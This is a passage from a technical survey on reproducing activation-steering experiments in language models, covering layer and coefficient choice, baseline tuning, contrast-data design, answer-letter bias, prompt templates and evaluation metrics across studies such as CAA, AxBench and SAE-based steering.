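The top layer was sometimes a poor choice, which the medians don't show. On the multiple-choice questions, it recovered less than 60% of the improvement in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. For hallucination on Llama, it raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer reached 0.80. For sycophancy on the same model, it scored 0.82, below the unsteered 0.86. Trying three layers instead of one is worth the extra ten runs, because with three the median gap to the best layer was 0.02, or one question out of 50.

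The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, leaving out the last ten of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, so "best" means best within that range. The score predicts only the layer, so the experimenter still has to sweep the coefficient.

### Predicting the layer from the output vocabulary

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a different predictor, based on the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final output step to the activation at an intermediate layer to find the top-ranked token. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which that token is the correct answer.

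This score had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.92 with the steering effect across a model's layers. Across 24 concepts, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted how steerable it was, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Part of the correlation across layers arises because both the score and the steering effect increase with depth. When Billa controlled for depth, a pooled correlation of 0.51 remained.

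The tests on Gemma 2 2B also show how much a small error in the layer can cost. Billa found the best of the 26 layers by exhaustive search and compared it with the layers chosen by two versions of the lens. This table lists the cases in which they missed:

| Task | Best layer | Layer chosen | Share of the best effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 | 99.7% |
| Word transformation | 23 | 22 | 88% |
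| Sequence | 24 | 21 | 47% |
| Analogy | 24 | 21 | 8% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 25 | −2% |

Being one layer off made little difference, so confusion over whether a paper counts layers from 0 or from 1 would have done little harm here. Being two or three layers off removed the effect in three of the four cases. The experiment was small, and the vectors for analogy and word transformation relied on only three and four target prompts, respectively.

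Many researchers steer at the middle layer by default. In a test that steered answers about London towards Paris, this had no effect on either of two models. Steering worked at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B but not at the middle layer, 13, and at layer 13 of OLMo 2 1B but not at the middle layer, 8. But refusal could be steered from the middle layer of a small Llama model, and steering also worked best near the middle in CAA's own layer sweep. Steering at the middle layer may therefore work for one kind of behaviour and have no effect on another.

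Billa also trained a linear classifier to recognise the concept at each layer. It was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. This seems to conflict with the success of d′, which also measures how well the examples separate. One difference is that accuracy above 93% has little room to rise, while d′ keeps growing as the groups move further apart. Another is that Hundia and colleagues left out the first ten layers. The logit lens needs a single correct token for each prompt, so it suits "The capital of England is" but not sycophancy or open-ended answers.

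### Baselines that nobody tuned

The best coefficient for one model can be useless for another. Dalili and colleagues compared their new method, COBRAS, with seven older ones on four models. For the baselines with a comparable strength setting, they took the ranges from an earlier paper on the ODESteer method: 20 to 23 for Falcon 7B, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5 7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 3 to 4 for Mistral 7B. They also tried a strength of 1 and reported the best result. Using Mistral's range on Falcon would mean steering at a fifth of the recommended strength or less.

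The models' absolute activation norms aren't reported, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from differences in norm. Norm is unlikely to be the only cause, because methods also differed on the same model. On a test of helpfulness, ODESteer got much worse at higher strengths on Mistral and Llama, while CAA often improved. CAA's best strength may therefore lie above the tested range, which came from a paper about ODESteer.

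Researchers usually tune their own method carefully, which can inflate its gain over an untuned baseline. Suppose a baseline scores 55 with default settings and 63 after tuning, while a new method scores 50 with default settings and 65 after tuning. Comparing the tuned new method with the default baseline gives a gain of 10 points. The gain is only 2 points if both methods are tuned, and the new method scores 5 points below the baseline if neither is.

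Dalili and colleagues did better than that, since they tried several strengths for some baselines and kept the best. The tuning was still uneven. They swept their own main setting from 0.1 to 1.0 and chose a value for each model, but used published settings for the baselines without a comparable strength. On TruthfulQA, scored by the share of answers that were both true and informative, the results were:

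| Model | COBRAS | Best baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 40.3% | 40.0% | 0.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 1.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 63.5% | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.7% | 69.2% | 0.5 points |

On Falcon, Mistral and Qwen, the lead is within the variation between runs, and slightly better tuning of a baseline could reverse it. The lead on Llama is harder to attribute to noise or baseline tuning.

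The same problem affects the choice of layer. Billa shows that choosing the layer with the logit lens works far better than using the middle layer, but the middle layer is a weak baseline. For three of the five tasks on Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens gave layer 24, the second-to-last, so a fixed rule of steering at the second-to-last layer would have given the same result for those tasks without any measurement.

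Reimplementers should therefore be careful with CAA scores from papers about other methods. A low score may reflect only a badly chosen coefficient, so it is a poor target to reproduce.

### A null result at one layer and one position

The absence of an effect at a single setting is much harder to interpret than the presence of one, which is at least evidence that the method can work. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) illustrates this difficulty. It studies the realization effect, in which people take different risks after a loss depending on whether the loss is settled or only on paper.

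Walsh and Barkett built a steering vector for Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt describing a settled outcome and one describing an open outcome. At layer 18, the settled version scored higher along the vector in 91% of validation pairs. They then added the vector at the final token while the model answered 648 questions about wagers and investments.

Steering had almost no effect on the answers. The median change was zero at every strength from −50 to +150. The average wager, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs, and it rose at the negative strength too. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the model represents the distinction without using it in these decisions, but they say the null result applies only to this configuration because they did not vary the layer or the position.

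The steering strength is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the norms of the activations. The steering vector had norm 1, and the largest vector added to the activations had norm 150. On the training pairs, the average gap between the two kinds of prompt along the steering direction was 417. If this measurement used the unit vector, the raw vector had a norm of 417, and the strongest test corresponds to a CAA coefficient of only 0.36, which is fairly mild. If it used the raw vector, that vector's norm was about 20, the square root of 417, and the coefficient is about 7, which is severe.

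The test still has some value under the mild reading, because the gap on the wager prompts was smaller, at 137 units, and a push of 150 would have been enough to cross it.

Walsh and Barkett argue that the strength can't be the problem, because reversing the sign of even a weak vector should reverse its effect. That would be convincing if the measurements could detect a small effect. But they tested only one negative strength, −50, and give no confidence intervals. If the true effect at that strength were a few francs, noise could easily hide the reversal.

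A second test suggests that steering had some effect. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify each situation, it chose "realized" 14% of the time without steering, 20% at +100 and 12% at −100. The shifts are small but in the expected directions. This test used a slightly different vector, and some prompts contained the instructions twice.

The layer is still the most obvious gap. Results from Gemma 2 2B show that a concept can be easy to read at a layer where steering has no effect, and that steering a slightly later layer may work. The direction's success at separating prompts therefore isn't a good reason to expect layer 18 to be the right place to steer. Walsh and Barkett propose sweeping layers 14 to 22 and steering every position. If that also had no effect, there would be a much stronger case that the model has a representation it doesn't use.

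### What a sweep can recover

A sweep can fill in some missing settings but not others:

| Missing information | Can a sweep over layers and coefficients replace it? |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | Yes |
| Layer | Yes, if the team tries several coefficients at each layer |
| Layer numbering from 0 or 1 | Yes, by testing the neighbouring layers |
| Sign of the vector | Yes, if the range includes negative coefficients |
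| Length of one vector | Yes, because the coefficient compensates for it |
| Lengths of several vectors that share a coefficient | Only with a separate sweep for each |
| Contrast data, token position or choice of feature | No |
| Scoring rule | No |
| The settings that the original authors used | No |

A successful sweep may not find the original setting, because several combinations of layer and coefficient can give similar scores. If a team needs the original setting, for example to check whether a published side effect is real, it has to ask the original researchers or find it in their code.

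If the team reports the best score on the questions it used to choose the setting, the sweep also creates the same bias as the CAA paper's choice of layer. Suppose there are 50 questions, every setting has a true accuracy of 50%, and the settings' errors are independent. The best of 5 settings would then score about 8 percentage points too high on average, the best of 15 about 12 and the best of 110 about 18. In a real sweep, all settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it still grows with the number of settings.

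Hundia and colleagues avoided this bias by computing d′ from the training data, choosing the layer and coefficient on validation data, and using the test data only for the final scores. Their results can therefore include a chosen layer that does worse than no steering. If they had chosen the layer and coefficient on the test questions, the table would probably not show such a failure.

A reimplementer can avoid selection bias in new results by choosing the layer and coefficient on separate questions, but can't remove the bias from published results. If the published score is the best from many settings tried on the test questions, a correct reimplementation will tend to score lower on new questions, even with the same layer and coefficient. Running a larger sweep on the original questions until the scores match would only reproduce the bias.

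## Experiments that vary the contrast data, the prompt format and the token position

A sweep can't recover missing contrast data, because each set of examples produces a different steering vector. If researchers name a behaviour but don't publish their examples or prompt template, anyone reproducing the work has to write new ones, and the new vector may represent something different from the original.

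Even the name of a behavior can be ambiguous. A team that knows only that a paper steered "corrigibility" could reasonably build any of three vectors, because Tan and colleagues used three datasets on corrigibility. One covers accepting a new goal that is more helpful, honest and harmless, one a neutral goal, and one a more dangerous goal. They also had three datasets on coordination: with different AI systems, with other versions of the same model, and with exact copies of it.

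*AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the target concept, so the vector may also encode those other differences. *AmbiSteer* (2026) describes a trade-off between two common designs. Pairs of written-out responses resemble the text that the model will later generate, but they also differ in wording and length. Multiple-choice pairs avoid this because they differ only in the answer letter, but they don't resemble the generated text.

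### Effects that vary between questions

Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and 50% for the test. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to measurements of m at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 2 means raising the multiplier by 1 raises m by 2, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

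Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset, and some questions always had a negative slope. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. In the myopic-reward dataset, the questions' steerability values fell into two clusters.

A mean slope can hide questions on which steering has the opposite effect. If 60% of questions have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the mean is 0.8, which looks like a moderate and consistent effect. With 50 test questions, as in the CAA paper, the standard error of that mean would be about 0.2. Two teams that drew different questions from the same dataset could easily report 0.6 and 1.0.

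### Why the answer letters need balancing

If the positive answer is "A" too often, a CAA vector also includes the difference between the letters. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the behaviour and one for the letter. In every contrast pair, the positive text's activation is 1 unit higher on the behaviour coordinate. On the letter coordinate, it is 3 units higher if the positive answer is "A" and 3 units lower if it is "B". Suppose also that adding the vector changes m by the sum of the vector's two coordinates if the matching answer is "A", and by its behaviour coordinate minus its letter coordinate if the matching answer is "B".

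| Training pairs with "A" as the positive answer | Vector | Change in m, matching answer "A" | Change in m, matching answer "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 3) | +4 | −2 |
| 75% | (1, 1.5) | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |

If "A" is also the matching answer to every test question, the first vector looks four times as strong as it should. If the test questions are balanced, all three vectors have an average effect of 1, but the first two shift the answers to half the questions in the wrong direction. A team that balances only its test questions would therefore measure the right average effect even though its vector is bad.

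Randomising the letters balances them only approximately. If a program tosses a fair coin for each of N pairs, the share of the letter effect left in the vector has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 5% for 400 pairs and 20% for 25 pairs. In the example, 20% would be 0.6 units of letter for every unit of behaviour, so a small dataset needs an exactly even split.

Tan and colleagues split the letters equally, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" in datasets with those answers. Even so, steering worked better towards one letter or word than the other. It worked better towards "B" in one of the corrigibility datasets and towards "A" in a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues don't identify the cause. Correcting for a model's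 general preference for "A" would not remove the bias, because that preference exists before steering and the bias is in how much steering changes the answer.

### Changing what the letters mean

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested the letter effect directly using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built the vectors with "A" always meaning taboo, "B" normal and "C" expected. They then kept the vectors, layer, position and strength fixed and changed only what the letters meant in the test questions.

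Steering should favour whichever letter now stands for the target label if the vector captures the label's meaning, but the old letter if it captures the letter itself. The table shows the average change in log odds for four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. A value of 4.63 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 100.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Change towards the old letter | Change towards the right meaning |
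|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the last two rows, all three letters have new meanings, and steering pushes the models slightly away from the intended label. Someone who tested the vectors only with the original letters would have seen a large effect and no sign of a problem.

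Gao and colleagues isolated a component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length that produced 96.3% of the letter effect. When they read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. This drop alone doesn't show that the vector then captures the meaning.

These vectors differ from standard CAA vectors. Each contrast pair used two situations rather than two answers to one question, the activation came from just before the answer, and the letters were not randomised. The steering also took place about three-quarters of the way through each model. Halfway through, vectors of the same length favoured the right meaning slightly more than the old letter. CAA's layer 13 of 32 is earlier still, so the problem may be smaller there.

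The result also varied by model and task. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, steering favoured the old letter in three models but the right meaning in Qwen2.5 7B. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, steering favoured the right meaning under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues steered middle layers in that test, so the layer, as well as the task, may explain the difference.

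### System prompts and chat templates

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They built each vector with a neutral system prompt, then added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They put the instruction either in the system prompt or before the user's question.

Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with the changed one, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, not the size of the effects. Steerability was lower on average after the change, especially for Qwen.

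The dataset also mattered more than the model. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.769 with the original prompts and 0.586 with the changed ones. Using the original questions on a different model may therefore reproduce the published pattern more closely than writing new questions for the original model.

Changing the prompt used to build a steering vector changes the vector. The more a new prompt altered the model's unsteered answers, the less the resulting vector resembled the original, with rank correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. Failing to report a system prompt may be harmless if the prompt only asks the model to be concise, but it is more serious if the prompt gives the model a personality.

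Some models can't use the original prompt format. Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, tried to make models behave like a particular AI agent either by putting a long description of the agent in the system prompt or by adding a steering vector without the description. A keyword check scored each answer out of 5. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.40 with neither, 2.00 with the description, and 1.80 with the best of four steering strengths.

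The chat template for Gemma 2 9B has no system role, so the program put the description at the start of the user's message. Gemma scored 0.80 with the description and 1.20 without it. Vasilenko concluded that the program had not created the intended condition and that the Gemma steering results could not be interpreted.

The lower score is not strong evidence that the template caused harm. With only five prompts, 0.80 and 1.20 correspond to totals of 4 and 6 points out of 25, and a difference of two keyword matches could easily be chance. Even so, the condition did not follow the plan, so it was not a suitable comparison for the steering. Comparing steered with unsteered answers would still have been valid, because neither used a system prompt.

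The same problem arises when moving a Llama experiment to Gemma 2. Tan and colleagues use a neutral system prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and concise assistant. On Gemma 2, a reimplementer has to drop that sentence or move it into the user's message, and either choice changes the experiment slightly.

### Seven ways to write the training prompts

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the training prompts on purpose. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the datasets that Tan and colleagues had tested, with 250 training questions and 500 test questions each. The training prompts varied in three ways:

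- The text either ended with the answer or stopped just before it.
- It either did or did not begin with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour.
- It either did or did not include five worked examples.

These choices give eight combinations, of which seven are usable. The other has no answer, instruction or examples, so its positive and negative texts would be identical. In the versions without an answer, the program read the activation at the last token of the prompt instead of the answer token. The test prompts always had the same format.

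All seven versions worked on average, and none was clearly the best. But with every version, steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Vectors from different prompt types were often quite different even for the same questions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. A reimplementer who guesses the wrong template may therefore get about the right average effect from a vector that points in an almost completely different direction. These results cover one model and multiple-choice tests, so they don't show that the vectors would be interchangeable in long answers.

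A template can also change which token the program reads. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading activations at a fixed index often captured the end-of-text marker or padding, the filler tokens that make texts the same length so that the model can process them together. The researchers instead located the closing bracket after the answer separately for each model. An instruction such as "read the second-to-last token" therefore works only if the reproduction uses the same tokenizer and padding as the original. Otherwise, the program can average meaningless activations without producing an error.

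### Predicting whether a vector will work

Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predicted how well steering would work on a dataset, and neither requires steering the model. One is d′, the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues later used to choose layers.

Directional agreement is the cosine similarity between each contrast pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. The average describes the pairs well if most of them differ in the same direction, but it may describe few of them if they differ in many directions.

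Braun and colleagues ranked the 36 datasets by steerability. The pair differences mostly pointed in a similar direction in the top six datasets but were much more scattered in the bottom six, where some were at right angles to the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement or separation had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

In a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun notes that agreement depends on how the examples are paired, although the vector does not. Suppose the positive activations are (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the negative ones are (0, 2) and (0, −2):

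| Pairing | Differences | Steering vector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with first, second with second | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 1.0 |
| First with second, second with first | (3, 4) and (3, −4) | (3, 0) | 0.6 |

Shuffling the negative examples would produce the same vector but much lower reported agreement. Separation would not change, because it is calculated from the positive and negative examples as two groups.

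If a reimplementation gives a weak result and agreement and separation are both low, the examples may not define a single direction, and the code may be fine. If both are high and steering still has no effect, the coefficient, the steered positions or the code are more likely causes. The evidence is a correlation across datasets on one model, so it gives no exact threshold for either measurement.

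### Redrawing the training examples

Even with the same template, the vector depends on which examples are in the training set. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random questions varied so much that they obscured any differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 questions, vectors from different samples had cosine similarities above 0.99. The CAA paper used 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour, so another random sample from the same question sets should make little difference. Using only a dozen newly written pairs is much more likely to change the vector.

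Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured how the choice of training examples affects results for 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, and a random control. They used 50 concepts for most methods. For each concept, they drew five sets of 24 training examples with different random seeds, keeping the training seed and steering coefficient fixed. A judge model rated the answers for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, from 0 to 2.

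The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 2B. The gain is the average improvement over no steering. The spread is the standard deviation across the five training sets, calculated for each concept and then averaged.

| Method | How it works | Gain | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | A written instruction, no training examples | 0.785 | 0 |
| A-PSR | A learned direction whose strength varies by token | 0.628 | 0.119 |
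| LoReFT | A learned change within a few dimensions | 0.534 | 0.124 |
| DiffMean | The difference of means, as in CAA | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| LAT | The main axis of variation among activation differences | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| Random | DiffMean with shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.034 |

For DiffMean, the spread is larger than the gain, so a reimplementer who tested one concept with one set of 24 examples could have found a small improvement or a small decline, depending on which examples they drew.

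The random control has almost the same spread as DiffMean, even though its vectors should contain no consistent information about the concept. Much of DiffMean's spread may therefore come from noise in generating and judging the answers rather than from the examples. A-PSR and LoReFT more clearly depend on the examples, since their spreads are more than three times as large as the control's, but their gains are also much larger.

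More examples seem to help DiffMean considerably. With the full 144 examples per concept, it gained 0.219 in a separate test on English prompts. That test was somewhat easier, since Prompt Steering and a sparse-autoencoder method, which didn't depend on the training examples, also gained about 0.05 more there. The easier test accounts for only about a quarter of DiffMean's increase. Model size also matters, since DiffMean gained 0.209 on Gemma 2 9B with just 24 examples.

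Yang and colleagues chose each coefficient using the full training data and kept it for the smaller sets. This isolates the effect of the examples, but a reimplementer with few examples might get better results than those in the table by retuning the coefficient.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector. For a small intervention, the change in the model's output is approximately

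change ≈ c × Jv

where c is the coefficient, v is the vector, and J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If some direction u has no effect on the output, then Ju = 0, and

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

Adding any multiple of u to the steering vector therefore leaves the output unchanged. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 4) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is 0.6.

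Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction at right angles to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B and five traits, including formality and sentiment. The average difference from the original vector's output was 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they treat a difference as negligible. With 100 independent prompts per condition, chance alone would give about 0.11, so this test found almost no difference.

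Another experiment compared the mean-difference vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the text scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

The general point is sound, but these experiments support it less strongly than the paper suggests:

- The random directions had length 1. If the steering vector has length 5, adding one gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, so similar behaviour is unsurprising.
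- The matrix J changes from prompt to prompt. A direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, and the proof doesn't show that any direction is inert for all of them.
- The paper estimates that 86% to 94% of dimensions are inert, but it does so by measuring where activations vary, not by measuring J. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection.
- Two vectors that barely change the output will also look equivalent. This is a particular concern for sentiment on Llama, where vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 gave similar scores.

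A test on the model's logits is more informative, because the added direction was as long as the steering vector. On Qwen, it changed the logits about as much as steering did (40.9 versus 43.7 for formality). The added direction therefore had a substantial effect on the model, even if the classifiers didn't detect it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was smaller than the difference between the steering vector and a random vector. The ratio on Qwen was 0.67 to 0.73, but we would expect about 0.71 even if every direction affected the output equally. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, while adding a direction of length 1 moves the vector by only 1, and 1/√2 is about 0.71. The ratios on Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because the steering vector had a larger effect there than the added direction.

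When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness on the kind they had used to build the vectors. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. That explanation is doubtful, since dividing by the standard deviation should make the difference smaller when the variance is higher.

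The seven prompt types are better evidence that quite different vectors can work about equally well, because Braun and colleagues measured their effects against no steering on 36 datasets. In the Gemma 3 risk-taking experiment, two vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 also produced similar behaviour. Both experiments found similar effects on particular tests, which doesn't show that the vectors would produce identical outputs on every prompt.

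### Comparing a new vector with the original

Matching the published behaviour therefore doesn't show that a team has recovered the original vector. Nor does a low cosine similarity show that the reimplementation failed. If the original vector is available, the two comparisons are most useful together:

| Behaviour | Cosine similarity | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | High | The new vector is close to the original |
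| Matches | Low | The effect was reproduced, possibly through a different direction |
| Differs | High | The coefficient, steered positions or scoring may differ |
| Differs | Low | The contrast data, template, layer or reading position may differ |

Whether a cosine similarity is high depends on the data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion vectors for a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, then rebuilt them once from each of two groups of five. The two anger vectors had a similarity of 0.65, and the two happiness vectors had a similarity of 0.60. A reimplementation that reached 0.6 with new speakers would be about as close to the original as the data allow.

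The same value would not show that the vector had captured the right emotion, because the similarity between anger and surprise across the two groups of speakers was 0.60, almost as high as the similarity between the two anger vectors. A team can estimate the effect of sampling noise by splitting its own examples in half, building a vector from each half, and comparing the two. If their similarity is 0.99 but the similarity to the original vector is 0.6, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference. The team should also compare its vectors with those for related behaviours.

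Agreement in behaviour is also more convincing when it extends beyond the original test format. In the NormBank experiment, a vector for the meaning "expected" and a vector for the letter "C" could have produced the same scores as long as "C" was the answer letter for "expected", but their scores would have differed once the letters changed. A team that has both vectors can test them on the same questions with new answer letters, or no letters, and see whether their effects still match.

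## Experiments that vary the evaluation and the comparison conditions

Two teams can steer the same model with the same vector, get the same outputs and still report different results if they score the outputs differently or compare them with different baselines.

### What each score measures

Researchers score steering results by answer-letter probability, accuracy, a judge model's ratings or keyword matching, which counts words associated with the target behaviour. In the original activation addition work, for example, Turner and colleagues steered a model towards weddings and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon".

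Suppose steering raises the probability of a target word from one in ten million to one in a thousand in one experiment, and the probability of one of two possible answers from 0.45 to 0.55 in another.

| Measure | One in ten million to one in a thousand | 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 10,000 | 1.22 |
| Change in log odds | 9.2 | 0.40 |
| Change in probability | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Expected count in 1,000 samples | From 0 to 1 | From 450 to 550 |
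| Most likely output | Unchanged | Switches |

A paper could truthfully report a 10,000-fold gain for the first experiment, but a reader would have to sample about 1,000 completions to see the word once, and would probably never see it with a top-p cut-off of 0.9. Jacopin's rhyme ratios had this problem. Logit differences have it too, because they can keep growing while every answer stays the same. The ratio in the second experiment is tiny, but the change reverses the answer of a program that always picks the likelier option.

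Keyword counts work for topics with their own vocabulary, but not for behaviours such as corrigibility. The counts can also fall as steering gets stronger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probabilities of most words peak and then decline, so a short keyword list may miss the words that replace them. Even accuracy depends on the code that extracts the answers, as it did with the GSM8K parser.

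### A proposal for standard evaluation

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, proposed that steering evaluations should use open-ended text, account for the probabilities behind the output, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include a baseline.

A model steered with CAA's corrigibility vector can answer the same question differently depending on the prompt format. Pres and colleagues asked such a model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as lettered options, the model chose "yes". Without the options, it answered that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

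In one test of the myopia vector, the question offered a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model wrote that it preferred "the latter option", an apparent failure, but another random seed could easily have produced the opposite answer. At that point in the sentence, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words favoured the earlier car.

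Their evaluation pipeline has four steps:

1. Take 50 open-ended prompts from the CAA paper and have GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of every continuation with and without steering.
3. Rescale the two sets of likelihoods separately.
4. Average the changes over the continuations on which the unsteered model did worst, meaning the least likely matching texts and the most likely opposing ones.

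They tested Llama 2 7B Chat with the original layer-13 vectors and a multiplier of 2. They also tested inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers selected attention heads towards truthful answers. The table gives the results for the worst 25% of continuations. Positive numbers are changes in the intended direction.

| Intervention | Rise for matching texts | Fall for opposing texts |
|---|---|---|
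| ITI, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, hallucination vector subtracted | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, hallucination vector added | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The myopia vector made both kinds of text less likely. A score that combined the two results would not show this. Pres and colleagues conclude that earlier papers may have overstated the success of these methods.

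The corrigibility result and the CAA paper's result can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. In the CAA paper, a multiplier of only 1 clearly raised GPT-4's rating of the same model's open-ended answers. Panickssery and colleagues scored text that the steered model wrote, whereas Pres and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to text written by GPT-4. The model might never write such text itself, a limitation that Pres and colleagues acknowledge.

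The pipeline also compares steering only with the unsteered model, not with a random vector, so we can't tell whether changes of 0.01 to 0.05 are larger than a random vector would cause. It rescales scores using just two continuations, the most likely opposing text and the least likely matching one, so a single unusual text can shift every score.

### AxBench and the choice of feature

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a much larger test. They drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for public sparse autoencoders for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions at 14 strengths. A judge scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. They used half of the instructions to choose the strength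 and the other half to measure the result.

Simple baselines scored highest. Prompting averaged 0.894 and LoRA 0.615, compared with 0.239 for a difference-of-means vector and 0.165 for autoencoder features. ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector that Wu and colleagues introduced, scored 0.543.

Choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled text raised the autoencoders' AUROC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157. A feature that responds to a concept in the input may do little to make the model write about it.

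Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used this distinction to select features. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector most strongly favours. Then they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and record the rank and probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens. The output score is the resulting change in

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

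Computing the output score takes one run of the model per feature. One layer-8 feature that responded to the word "primary" had an output score of 0.000005, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature for hair scored 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair.

Arad and colleagues then evaluated Gemma 2 9B on AxBench's concepts, leaving out features with low output scores:

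| Method | Evaluated by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score of at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
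| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe. At layer 31, the score rose by 0.330, but 0.247 of that also appeared in their unfiltered rerun. The filter raised the score by a factor of 1.2 at layer 31 and 1.9 at layer 20. Whatever raised the unfiltered scores might also have raised those of ReFT-r1 and the difference-of-means vector, which Arad and colleagues did not rerun. Their lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is therefore uncertain.

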